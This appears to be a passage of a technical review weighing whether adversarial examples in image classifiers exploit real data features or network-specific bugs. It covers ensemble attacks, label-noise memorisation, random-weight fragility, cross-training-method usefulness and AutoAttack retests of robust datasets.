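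A linear case with two classes shows why this should isolate quirks. Suppose network $i$ scores an image $x$ by $(s + q_i)\cdot x$, where $s$ is the weights that all the networks learned from the data and $q_i$ is a quirk of that one network. The first term pulls the image along $s + q_0$, where $q_0$ is the target's quirk. The second pulls it along $-s$ minus the average of the ten other quirks. If the pulls are equally strong, $s$ cancels. The average of ten unrelated quirks is a short vector, so mostly $q_0$ remains. Unrelated directions in 3,072 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so a shift along $q_0$ hardly affects any other network's score. In a real attack, $s$ cancels less completely, because the second pull is weak while the ensemble is confident and grows only when the image begins to fool it.

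Nakkiran tested the attacked images on a ResNet-18 that was not used to make them. He then repeated the $D_{\text{det}}$ experiment, in which a network learns from attacked images labelled with the next class in a fixed order, and measured the network's accuracy against both the true and the shifted labels. The attacks could change an image by at most 8/255 in the L-infinity norm or 2.5 in the L2 norm.

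| Attack | Fools the target network | New network gives the target class | Retrained network, true labels | Retrained network, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Ensemble attack, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Ensemble attack, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The ensemble attack fooled its target almost as often as PGD did, but its examples almost never transferred to other networks. A network trained on them learned to associate the visible content with the wrong labels, as one would expect if the perturbations contained no useful information about the target class.

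The 2.5% slightly overstates how little there is to learn from the perturbations. The second term of the loss rewards any change that makes the true class more obvious to the ensemble, so the perturbation may add true-class patterns, which the retrained network then ties to the wrong label. The visible content also predicts the shifted label perfectly, so the network could fail to learn a weak pattern in the perturbation. Random labels avoid both problems, because neither the content nor an added true-class pattern helps to predict them. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) ran this version in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Their network reached 11.3% on ordinary photographs, where guessing gives 10%, so there was almost nothing to learn from the ensemble attack's perturbations. The same procedure with ordinary PGD gave 62.0%.

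The PGD rows of the table complicate the opposing view too. Engstrom and colleagues had answered Nakkiran that networks trained on their $D_{\text{det}}$ do better on the true labels than on the shifted ones. They argued that if PGD added only a trace of non-robust features, the network would have learned mainly from the visible content. In Nakkiran's L-infinity replication, the network did learn mainly from the visible content, with 40.4% of its answers matching the shifted labels and 23.7% the true ones. Under his L2 budget the true labels came out slightly ahead, and they were far ahead in the original experiment, which used a smaller L2 budget and 100 steps instead of 10. Because the result depends on the attack's settings, the comparison is weak evidence by itself. The 23.7% is still evidence for predictive patterns in PGD's perturbations, since a network that learned only the visible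 content would score about as low as the 2.5% from the ensemble attack.

### Fragility from memorised labelling errors

The ensemble attack shows that bugs exist near photographs but does not explain where they come from. Nakkiran's "adversarial squares" illustrate one possible source, using data with no hidden patterns to exploit. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 picture and either all white (every value $+1$) or all black (every value $-1$). Each value also gets random noise of up to 0.1, and one image in ten has the wrong label. A linear classifier can tell white from black under any attack that changes each value by up to 0.9.

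He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it matched 99.9% of their labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each pixel value by 0.01 was then enough to flip its prediction on almost every test image. A network stopped after one pass through the data was robust, so the fragility came later, as the network memorised the errors. The effect requires both wrong labels and pixel noise. The wrong labels give the network errors to memorise, and the pixel noise lets it distinguish the mislabelled images, since all the white images would otherwise be identical.

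A rough linear calculation shows why 0.01 suffices even though the pixel noise is ten times larger. To pick out the mislabelled images, the network has to respond to their particular noise. Noise spread evenly between $-0.1$ and $0.1$ has a standard deviation of 0.058 per value, and it typically shifts a linear score with weights $w$ by $0.058\,\|w\|_2$, because most of the contributions cancel. An attacker who moves every value by 0.01 in the direction given by the sign of its weight shifts the score by $0.01\,\|w\|_1$. With 3,072 normally distributed weights, that is about $0.44\,\|w\|_2$, more than seven times the effect of the noise. A network sensitive enough to tell images apart by their noise is therefore very easy to attack.

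Szegedy and colleagues had proposed that adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets, and Tanay and Griffin objected that nothing explains why training should produce them. Memorised label errors would provide an explanation. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) argues that a classifier which fits every label in a noisy training set misclassifies a small region around each mislabelled point. With enough data, a random input is very unlikely to fall in one of these regions, so test accuracy stays high, but every input has one nearby. *Fit without fear* (2021) compares the regions to raisins in bread, which random noise seldom hits but a directed search easily finds.

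Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, proved a version that holds for any data distribution. Take a region $C$ that contains a share $\mu(C)$ of the data, and let $N$ be the number of balls of radius $\rho/2$ needed to cover it, where $\rho$ is the attacker's budget. Let $\eta$ be the share of wrong labels. If the number of training examples is at least

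$$m \ge \frac{8N}{\mu(C)\,\eta}\,\log\frac{2N}{\delta},$$

then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier that fits all the training labels is open to attack on at least $\mu(C)/4$ of the data. With that many examples, each well-populated ball contains a mislabelled one, and every other point in the ball lies within $\rho$ of it.

However, $N$ can grow exponentially with the number of pixels. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the theorem would need about $10^{784}$ examples to explain an effect that experiments already show with 50,000. They also prove that no general theorem can do much better. For some distributions, a classifier can fit every wrong label in an exponentially large training set and stay robust by confining each error to a tiny isolated region. Real networks evidently don't do this, and the reason must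 lie in the kinds of function they tend to learn. In the linear calculation above, for instance, the sensitivity needed to memorise a few images applies to every image.

Standard image datasets contain wrong labels. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) shows examples from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and reports that adversarially trained networks fail to fit some of the mislabelled images, along with some unusual but correctly labelled ones. But the squares probably exaggerate the harm from wrong labels, because Paleka and Sanyal found that human labelling mistakes damage robustness less than the same number of random errors.

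### Fragility without any data

Networks can also be vulnerable to adversarial attacks before any training. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely, 2020) studies networks with random weights whose layers get narrower towards the output. For most of them, gradient descent finds a change of size roughly $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ that flips the output for a typical input $x$ with $d$ values. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends this result to a wide range of layer widths. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proves that such changes exist for random convolutional networks, the type common in image classification.

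Bartlett and colleagues trace the effect to near-linearity. For a linear function $f(x) = w \cdot x$, the shortest change that flips the sign has length $|f(x)|/\|w\|$. A random $w$ is nearly perpendicular to $x$, so $f(x)$ is small and the distance is about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$. For a uniformly grey CIFAR-10 image, with every value 0.5, this estimate is exactly 0.5, a common L2 budget. The theorems add constant factors that grow with depth, so the match is only suggestive.

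These results apply to trained classifiers only if training preserves the near-linearity, which Bartlett and colleagues leave open. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022) shows that the vulnerability persists under any training algorithm in the "lazy" regime, where the weights of a very wide network hardly move from their random starting values. The weights of practical networks usually move further. Fragility that comes from random starting weights would also differ between random starts, so it could explain why an example fools one network, but not why PGD examples transfer to other networks at high rates.

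### Is the definition of a non-robust feature empty?

Nakkiran avoids Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a non-robust feature because he considers it vacuous. He argues that every data distribution has non-robust features under that definition, because for every robust feature there is a non-robust feature that agrees with it on all the data. We therefore learn nothing about a particular distribution by showing that it has them.

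The squares make this easy to check. Let $f$ be $+1$ for bright images and $-1$ for dark ones. It is robust, and its correlation with the label is 0.8 because one label in ten is wrong. Define $f'$ to equal $f$ when all of an image's values lie within 0.1 of $+1$, or all within 0.1 of $-1$, and to equal $-f$ for every other image. The distribution never produces those other images, so $f'$ also has a correlation of 0.8. But an attacker can flip the sign of $f'$ by pushing a single value just past the 0.1 limit. With 3,072 noisy values, at least one is almost always so close to the limit that a change of 0.001 is enough.

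Goh's contaminated features, which mix a robust pattern with a useless fragile direction, show a related gap in the definition. Nakkiran's objection is more fundamental, because $f'$ needs no fragile direction in the data. It is fragile only because of the values someone assigned it on images that never occur, so having such a feature is a property of the classifier rather than of the data.

The relabelled datasets are the best evidence against this view, as they were against Goh's objection. A new network would learn nothing about ordinary photographs from an attack that worked by reversing something like $f'$, but it learns a good deal from PGD's perturbations.

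In response to the wider charge, Engstrom and colleagues say they never claimed that all adversarial examples are features. They accept that the ensemble attack and the squares are bugs, but maintain that removing the bugs would not make networks robust. They also argue that the squares support their view, because the same networks stay robust on squares with correct labels, which shows that the dataset matters. The two sides still disagree about how often an ordinary attack produces a bug.

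### Measuring how often ordinary attacks find bugs

Crawford and colleagues built a measure for this. They attack one network and then check how far the attacked image changes the average output $\tilde f$ of four others, trained identically from different random starts. The score is

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\left(\tilde f(x)\,\|\,\tilde f(x_{\text{adv}})\right)}{\bar J_{y,t}}.$$

The numerator is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the class probabilities that the ensemble of other networks assigns to the original and the attacked image. The denominator $\bar J_{y,t}$ is the average of the same distance between clean images of the original class $y$ and clean images of the class $t$ that the attack produced. A score near 1 means that the attack changed the ensemble's predictions about as much as replacing a cat photograph with a dog photograph would. A score near 0 means that the ensemble's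 predictions hardly changed, which Crawford and colleagues take as the sign of a bug.

The experiment used targeted PGD with 100 steps and L-infinity budgets against four kinds of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.10, with each network's robust accuracy in brackets.

| Budget | Standard training | Sharpness-aware minimisation | Standard training on a robust dataset | Adversarial training |
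|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% (66.5%) | 27.8% (79.1%) | – | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% (3.7%) | 16.2% (7.5%) | 40.3% (42.2%) | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% (0.7%) | 3.8% (0.7%) | 30.9% (9.3%) | 42.8% (78.8%) |
| 8/255 | 0.2% (0.7%) | 0.2% (0.6%) | 9.6% (2.0%) | 36.6% (61.6%) |
| 16/255 | – | – | – | 24.5% (14.2%) |
| 32/255 | – | – | – | 3.5% (1.4%) |

For the standard network, most successful attacks at the smallest perturbation budget exploited bugs, and almost none did at 8/255. The adversarially trained network showed the same decline, but at much larger budgets. Crawford and colleagues conclude that bugs often need smaller perturbations than features do, that PGD tends to exploit features when the budget is large enough, and that adversarial training protects against both.

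The bugs remain despite the fall to 0.2%, because any bug within 3/255 of an image is also within 8/255 of it. As a share of all test images, bugs rise from about a fifth at 1/255 to more than a third at 3/255, because many more attacks succeed. At still larger budgets, PGD keeps lowering the loss and ends at images that also affect the other networks. Nakkiran's ensemble attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time at 8/255 but hardly ever fooled a new network, so almost every image has a bug within that distance. $JS_\Delta$ describes where a particular attack ends up, and a different attack could give very different shares.

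The 0.10 threshold for counting as a feature is also low. At 8/255, 99.8% of successful attacks passed it, whereas in Nakkiran's test only 52.1% of PGD examples at that budget made a new network give the target class, though that network was smaller. Many examples probably combine a pattern shared across models with a quirk of one model, and Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous spectrum.

They also ran a check that did not involve other networks. During training they had randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured the images, which pushes a network towards patterns that survive such changes. They then applied the same changes to attacked test images. Ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's class 95.1% of the time. Examples from the ensemble attack kept it only 3.9% of the time, and in 85.7% of cases the network returned to the correct answer. So these bugs occupy small,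 irregular regions that an image leaves when it is changed slightly. However, the test used a large budget of 16/255, which lets ordinary PGD move far into the region of the wrong class, so part of the difference may come from how far into that region each attack goes.

### Removing the bugs and leaving the features

When Crawford and colleagues plotted the loss for the attacker's class around attacked images, they found narrow, steep-sided dips at the bugs and much gentler ones at examples that also affected other networks. This suggested a treatment. Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, is a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low even when they shift a little:

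$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\epsilon\|<r} L(w+\epsilon, x, y)\right].$$

The formula resembles the one for adversarial training, but the perturbation $\epsilon$, limited to size $r$, changes the weights instead of the image. Yihao Zhang and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that SAM also steers networks towards robust features, because it gives some robustness to small attacks without lowering ordinary accuracy.

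SAM cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, it cut the share at 3/255 from 34.7% to 0.2%. To test whether SAM also made the features more robust, Crawford and colleagues used an attack that follows only the ensemble's gradient, so that it works through patterns the networks share, and recorded the smallest change that fooled the network under test. The features were no more robust with SAM than with standard training. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 length of the change was 0.38 for both, compared with 1.61 for adversarial training. On SVHN, it was 0.65 for standard training, 0.59 for SAM and 1.03 for adversarial training.

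This is the best evidence so far that bugs and features are separate weaknesses, because a change in training reduced one and did not change the other. It also supports Engstrom and colleagues' claim that fixing bugs is not enough, because robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 66.5% to 79.1% for perturbations of size 1/255, but only from 3.7% to 7.5% at 3/255, and not at all at 5/255.

### Why robust datasets give only partial robustness

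Bugs might also explain why standard training on a robust dataset (photographs rebuilt to carry mainly the features of a robust model) produces a much less robust network than adversarial training does. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, the network trained on rebuilt images had 2.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. The first network might have learned robust features from the rebuilt images but still had bugs that attacks could exploit.

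The scores count against this. At 8/255, only 9.6% of the successful attacks scored below 0.10, so about 90% of them also affected the other networks. Crawford and colleagues then used this network as the filter for a second round of rebuilding. If it had relied on robust features, the new images should have looked like the classes on their labels. Instead, they looked like the random photographs the procedure started from, as they do when the filter is an ordinary network.

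Their explanation is that a dataset does not determine which features a network learns from it. Robust features may be combinations of many non-robust ones, so an image rebuilt to show the robust features also contains non-robust features that standard training can use. On this account, the gap is a failure of the rebuilding procedure and has little to do with bugs. However, if the comparison networks learned from the same rebuilt images, their agreement might partly reflect artefacts that the procedure left in those images.

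### What agreement between random starts can show

$JS_\Delta$ depends on the assumption that networks with different random starts share what comes from the data and differ in what is accidental. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) provide some support in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, which found that the regions networks assign to each class were very similar across repeated runs of one architecture, but that the boundaries changed visibly when the architecture changed. Each of Crawford and colleagues' comparisons uses networks of only one architecture, so a blind spot that every ResNet-50 develops regardless of the photographs' content would look like a feature of the data.

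The assumption can also fail in the other direction. If one network learns a weak but real pattern that the other four miss, an attack on that pattern will look like a bug. Somepalli and colleagues found that networks near the size at which they can just fit the training data have boundaries broken into many small regions that do not recur between runs, while very narrow and very wide networks are much more consistent, so the share of bugs may depend heavily on network width.

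Comparisons across architectures provide a little evidence against this view. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarial examples made on adversarially trained models transfer across architectures better than those made on standard models, so some weaknesses are not peculiar to one design. In *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, Tsilivis (2022) computed adversarial examples without training a network, using a formula that describes very wide networks in the lazy regime. These examples fooled trained networks in that regime, and the features he derived from the formula were surprisingly consistent across architectures. However, networks with different architectures still share a lot, including training by gradient descent, and adversarial examples that exploit a shared bias would transfer just as well as those that exploit a pattern in the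 data.

Transfer alone doesn't show whether adversarial examples exploit patterns in the data or a bias that models share. The relabelling experiments do, because a shared bias with no basis in the data would let attacks transfer but wouldn't help a network trained on the relabelled examples to classify unmodified images. Ordinary PGD examples transfer and also support this learning, so they must depend partly on patterns in the data, although the architecture may determine which patterns a network learns. Engstrom and colleagues allow for this when they say that some predictive features may be learnable only by certain architectures.

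Crawford and colleagues checked their measure against learning only at two extremes, ordinary PGD examples and examples deliberately made not to transfer. A fuller test would group ordinary PGD examples by score, give each group random target labels, and train a network of a different design on each group. If accuracy on real photographs rose with the score, the measure would be tracking patterns in the data. If a network trained on a high-scoring group did no better than chance on real photographs, the examples in that group would more likely exploit a bias of the original architecture.

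## The view that non-robust features are shortcuts of the training method

The relabelled datasets are the best evidence that attacks exploit patterns in the data, but they may be flawed because every image in them was made using a trained model. A network trained on them may have learned patterns that come from that model rather than from photographs. Or it may have learned patterns that photographs contain but that help only networks trained in the same way as the attacked model.

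### Learning from a model's mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar result without modifying any images. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for just two passes through the data, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. He then used it to label all 50,000 training images and kept the 18,768 that it got wrong, with its wrong answers as their labels. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these mislabelled images classified 49.7% of the test images correctly.

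Wallace explains this as distillation, in which one model is trained on another model's outputs. Even wrong outputs contain information about how a model classifies images. He argues that the relabelled datasets are a special case of distillation, because their labels are also outputs of the attacked model.

The images can even come from a different task. Wallace trained a network on MNIST digits to 99.1% accuracy and used it to label Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, so a dress might get the label "8". A new network trained on the clothing images with these labels recognised 91.04% of real digits, or 94.5% when he first rescaled the images to match the digits' average brightness and contrast.

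In another experiment, Wallace scattered 32 points in a square, labelled them at random and trained a small network until it classified all 32 correctly. He then moved points across the network's decision boundary, gave them the labels of the side they landed on, and trained a new network on them. The new network classified 23 of the original 32 points correctly. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in a hundred. Since the original labels were random, the new network can only have recovered what the old one had memorised, which would not have helped it classify new points.

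Engstrom and colleagues replied that the new networks couldn't have copied the original network's weights, because the effect also appeared across different architectures. They could only have copied its features, as Engstrom and colleagues had claimed. The reply suggested that Wallace's first model mislabeled a horse on a green background as a frog because it associated green with frogs. A new network trained on that mistake learns the same association, which often gives the correct label on real photographs. Engstrom and colleagues also doubted that a deep network can be recovered from an arbitrary set of its outputs, since other researchers had failed to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its outputs on random noise.

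The reply is convincing for the relabelled datasets. Copying a model's responses to useless directions wouldn't help a new network classify photographs. Nakkiran's ensemble attack confirms this, since almost all the labels in his dataset were also the attacked model's own answers, yet a network could learn almost nothing about real images from it. Wallace's mislabelled photographs also differ from $D_{\text{rand}}$, because a model had mislabelled them based on their visible content, whereas the labels in $D_{\text{rand}}$ were random until the attack added something to the images that matched them.

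The clothing experiment does show that a network can reconstruct much of another model's behaviour from indirect evidence. A network's accuracy after training on a relabelled dataset is therefore a poor measure of how much information about the classes the dataset's perturbations contain.

### Usefulness to other kinds of learning

Ang Li and colleagues make a different objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, pointing out that a pattern can be useful for classification and still be meaningless. For instance, if someone plants a "backdoor" by stamping a small square on every training picture of a cat, a network will learn that the square means "cat". Li and colleagues suspect that non-robust features are similar shortcuts, and propose that a truly useful feature should help under several training methods.

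The comparison with backdoors is imperfect, because nobody stamps squares on the test photographs. A network that relies on the square gains nothing on clean images, while non-robust features do help on them. But the proposed test doesn't depend on the comparison. It uses four training methods:

- Supervised learning trains a network to predict labels.
- Contrastive learning trains it to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same photograph and different outputs for different photographs.
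- Masked-image modelling hides parts of an image and trains the network to fill them in.
- Diffusion training adds noise to an image and trains the network to remove it.

The last three methods are self-supervised, meaning they use no labels. Each produces an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers. To turn the encoder into a classifier, researchers keep its weights fixed and train a linear classifier on those numbers with labels.

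For this test, a feature $g$ is a filter that takes an image and returns an image containing only that feature. Let $f_T^{(g)}$ be the encoder that method $T$ learns from the filtered images. The usefulness of $g$ under $T$ is the accuracy of the best linear classifier $p$ on top of that encoder:

$$U(g,T) = \max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbf{1}\left[p\big(f_T^{(g)}(x)\big) = y\right].$$

Relative usefulness divides this by $U(T)$, the accuracy that the same method reaches with the original images. Cross-paradigm relative usefulness is the lowest of these ratios over all the methods:

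$$\min_T \frac{U(g,T)}{U(T)}.$$

The definition of robustness is the same except that the classifier must be right under the worst perturbation within the budget. (The published formula has a maximum over perturbations where it needs a minimum, which would make the attacker help the classifier.)

Li and colleagues built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and of Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. They took the features for both versions from supervised models. The table gives the relative usefulness of each version.

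| Images | Features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked-image | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Robust | 0.880 | 0.791 | 0.896 | 0.831 |
| CIFAR-10 | Non-robust | 0.914 | 0.433 | 0.307 | 0.512 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Robust | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.691 | 0.861 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Non-robust | 0.645 | 0.074 | 0.134 | 0.141 |

On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio is 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. For Tiny-ImageNet, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* gives the minima as 0.672 and 0.134, but the lowest entries in its table are 0.691 and 0.074, which makes the contrast slightly larger. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one training method, while robust features are useful to all four.

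### Did the extraction decide the result?

The two versions of the images differ in the robustness of their features and also in their labels, which match the visible content only in the robust version. To make a non-robust CIFAR-10 image, Li and colleagues started from a random photograph and added a perturbation with an L2 norm of at most 0.5, so that a standard supervised network responded to the result much as it did to some other photograph. They then gave it the other photograph's label. The image might show a ship but be labelled "frog", with only the faint perturbation connecting it to frogs.

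A supervised network is trained on the labels, so detecting the perturbation lowers its loss. A self-supervised encoder is trained without labels, so its training favors the perturbation no more than any other faint detail. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a typical photograph differs from the average image by an L2 length of about 14. A perturbation of length 0.5 accounts for only about 0.1% of the squared differences, and a method that learns to reconstruct pixels could ignore it with almost no increase in error. The linear classifier must then predict "frog" from features that mostly describe a ship.

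The low scores could therefore mean that self-supervised encoders ignore faint patterns when they are unrelated to the rest of the picture. In a real photograph of a frog, the same patterns appear alongside the frog's other visible features, and an encoder might well represent them there.

Li and colleagues also extracted non-robust features from the three self-supervised models, which partly addresses the dependence on supervised models. They report that these features don't carry over to other methods either. The next table gives accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images when the extraction started from random noise instead of a photograph, where guessing would give 10%.

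| Source of the features | Supervised learner | Contrastive learner | Masked-image learner | Diffusion learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive model | 18.71% | 60.02% | 10.09% | 13.66% |
| Masked-image model | 12.02% | 21.65% | 22.19% | 15.47% |
| Diffusion model | 14.07% | 14.11% | 18.07% | 31.08% |

Each set of features was most useful to the method it came from. The contrastive learner reached 60.02% accuracy with features extracted from a contrastive model starting from noise, so it can use non-robust features. Its accuracy was 41.80% when the extraction started from photographs. Visible content in the photographs may have competed with the perturbation, although the extraction from noise also ran for ten times as many steps.

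The supervised learner's 18.71% on the contrastive model's features is the best evidence for Li and colleagues' view. This network was trained with labels, the images contained no visible picture it could have learned from instead, and a contrastive learner found plenty of information in the same images. The masked-image and diffusion rows are less informative because even the matching learners got little from those features.

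A fairer test would train all four kinds of encoder on ordinary photographs before measuring which patterns they represent. Researchers would attack each encoder through a linear classifier, with random target classes. They would adjust the attacks until each set of perturbations was equally easy to learn from for a second encoder of the same kind, trained from a different random start. Then, keeping the encoders fixed, they would fit a new linear classifier to every combination of encoder and attacked images and test it on unmodified photographs. Because the target classes are random, a classifier could do better than chance only if its encoder represented something in the perturbations. Some of what it represented might be the leaked robust features that Goh measured, so the test would need a control with attacks on robust models.

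If the contrastive encoder failed this test on the supervised model's perturbations, the patterns would be specific to supervised learning. They would still be in the photographs, since a supervised network can use them to classify photographs it has never seen. Cross-paradigm usefulness takes the minimum over training methods, which is a demanding standard for a "real" feature. For example, contrastive learning usually recolours its training images at random, which teaches the encoder to ignore much of their colour. Colour would therefore score badly, even though blue sky is evidence for an aeroplane.

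### Attacks across training methods

If each training method learns its own non-robust features, attacks should transfer poorly between methods. Li and colleagues first attacked the same networks in two ways, raising either the classification loss or the contrastive loss, at an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Raising either loss had little effect on the other. For example, the contrastive attack lowered classification accuracy from 78.51% to 70.31%.

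Part of that gap came from how contrastive losses are computed. Accuracy fell to 33.20% when the attack pushed the encoder's output as far as possible from its original value, without the random alterations and extra layers that contrastive training uses. The researchers accept that the separation between methods is not absolute.

They then used the classification loss for every attack and varied only the network. Attacks transferred well among three supervised architectures, but poorly between supervised and contrastive ResNets. These ResNets shared an architecture and training data and differed mainly in what they were trained to do, so neither shared architecture nor shared data can fully explain why attacks transfer.

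Self-supervised networks are also vulnerable to adversarial attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compares seven self-supervised ResNet-50s with a supervised one on ImageNet. Averaged over several kinds of attack, the supervised network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 34.5%, a relative loss of 55%. The self-supervised networks lost between 46% and 57%; most lost somewhat less than the supervised network, and one lost slightly more. Attacks on models trained to outline or locate objects caused similar losses whichever of these encoders the models used.

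The details of a training method can matter more than whether it uses labels. Çağatan and colleagues tested three versions of MoCo, a contrastive method, and found losses of 71%, 52% and 46%. They attribute most of the improvement between the first two versions to an extra nonlinear stage in the second version's training. If non-robust features are shortcuts of the training method, then design choices as small as this one have to count as part of the method.

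In a follow-up to both papers, *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for features that are neither robust nor useful. They trained classifiers to tell drones from everything else, attacked the images towards random labels, and trained new classifiers on the attacked images. With one of three architectures, the new classifiers did no better than chance, even on held-out attacked images. With the other two, they were almost perfect on attacked images but, at the largest attack budget, no better than chance on the original images.

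Lau and colleagues conclude that training can produce fragile features that don't help with the task. But the largest perturbation budget in their experiment was 0.5 per pixel value, which is enough to turn any photograph uniformly grey if the values run from 0 to 1. Performance on the original images improved as the budget shrank, so the experiment provides little evidence about perturbations too small to notice.

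### The robust dataset under stronger attacks

Ilyas and colleagues offered the robust dataset $D_R$ as evidence that standard training can produce a fairly robust network when only the data is changed. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, retested this with AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks designed to expose defences that only appear to work. One is a refined version of PGD, and another, Square, searches by trial and error without using gradients.

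They trained four networks on the version of $D_R$ that Ilyas and colleagues had released:

| Network | Unmodified images | PGD, L2 budget 0.5 | AutoAttack, L2 budget 0.5 | AutoAttack, L2 budget 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple convolutional network | 65.25% | 63.73% | 0.47% | 10.42% |
| AlexNet | 57.07% | 26.58% | 0.62% | 8.11% |
| VGG11 | 68.41% | 47.49% | 6.94% | 26.33% |
| ResNet20 | 72.36% | 35.71% | 0.19% | 7.21% |

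PGD barely affected the simple network, yet AutoAttack fooled it on almost every image. The results were similar for a robust dataset built for the study from a model trained against L-infinity attacks. At a budget of 8/255, the simple network had 52.91% accuracy under PGD and 0.00% under AutoAttack.

Tsilivis and colleagues trace the false robustness to vanishing gradients. Suppose the weights of the linear classifier from the background section are multiplied by 100, so that its score for the "cat" picture rises from 0.5 to 50. The classifier is just as fragile as before, because a change of 0.1 per pixel now lowers the score by 60 instead of 0.6 and still flips the answer. But the predicted probability of "cat" is now so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to 1. The gradient of the loss is proportional to the gap between that probability and 1, so it can come out as exactly zero, which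 leaves PGD with no direction to follow. An attack that works on the scores instead of the loss isn't affected.

The networks behaved as this explanation predicts. They were extremely confident about nearly every test image, and their gradients shrank towards zero on the images they classified correctly. Tsilivis and colleagues also ran the four parts of AutoAttack separately on the simple network from the table, at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The network's accuracy was 60.02% under the PGD variant that uses the ordinary loss, and less than 0.1% under each of the other three attacks, including Square.

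They saw the same failure with their own method, which adjusts the training images directly until a model trained on them resists attack. A simple network trained on the adjusted images had 67.03% accuracy under PGD and 0.00% under AutoAttack. With adversarial training, the same network had 31.49% accuracy under PGD and 26.18% under AutoAttack.

Ilyas and colleagues' original result may still hold. Their own check with a different loss barely lowered accuracy, so their network probably didn't have this fault. Li and colleagues at first seemed to confirm the collapse, reporting that accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5 fell from 15.71% under PGD to 3.65% under AutoAttack. In their later, revised figures, accuracy under AutoAttack was 19.49% with random flips and crops of the training images, which are standard practice, and 8.24% without them. The higher figure is close to the 21.85% that Ilyas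 and colleagues had measured with PGD. Tsilivis and colleagues used neither flips nor crops, and trained three of their four networks for 2,000 passes through the data, compared with 50 for Li and colleagues' supervised networks.

Self-supervised encoders gained almost no robustness from training on a robust dataset. Under AutoAttack at an L-infinity budget of 4/255, the contrastive encoder had 0.23% accuracy, compared with 0.22% after training on ordinary images. The masked-image encoder's accuracy rose from 2.33% to 2.73%, and the diffusion encoder's fell slightly. But the procedure used to build the robust dataset is meant to make non-robust features useless for predicting the label, not to remove them from the images, so it should not stop a method that trains without labels from learning them.

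The 19.49% result is enough for Engstrom and colleagues to keep $D_R$ as their counterexample, because they need only one ordinary training procedure that gives some real robustness. But training on the same images can also produce a network with no robustness, depending on routine choices such as whether to flip and crop them. This fits the view of Crawford and colleagues that a dataset doesn't determine what a network learns from it.

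## The view that fragility comes from how networks store and mix features

Two networks can learn the same patterns from the same photographs but store them differently. A pattern may therefore be good evidence for a class even if the way a network stores it makes the network's answer easy to flip. Researchers have investigated several possible causes: the use of small patterns apart from the objects they belong to, too little room inside the network, and residue that training leaves in the weights.

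### Small parts of meaningful patterns

Ilyas and colleagues argue that standard networks use predictive patterns that people can't see, but they leave open what those patterns are. They could be artefacts of the dataset, unrelated to anything a person would recognise in the picture. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon suspect that many are small pieces of recognisable things, such as the texture of a dog's nose. The texture occurs together with a larger pattern, the whole dog, that a robust feature responds to. They therefore call a feature that responds to the texture entangled. An attacker can add a trace of nose texture with a tiny change, which passes for noise because it doesn't look like a dog, even though the texture is meaningful.

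To test this, they trained ResNet-50s on relabelled CIFAR-10 datasets built like $D_{\text{rand}}$ and $D_{\text{det}}$, then tested the networks on photographs rebuilt in the same way as the robust dataset $D_R$. Rebuilding should remove any artefact that the robust filter ignores, so a network that relies on artefacts should do no better than chance (10%), while one that relies on entangled features should do better. The table gives accuracy for filters trained with different L2 budgets, where a budget of 0 means standard training.

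| Training data | Ordinary test images | Filter 0 | Filter 1/16 | Filter 1/4 | Filter 1/2 | Filter 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.1% | 58.3% | 79.9% | 75.1% | 69.2% | 56.3% |
| $D_{\text{rand}}$ | 46.8% | 38.8% | 23.3% | 22.1% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
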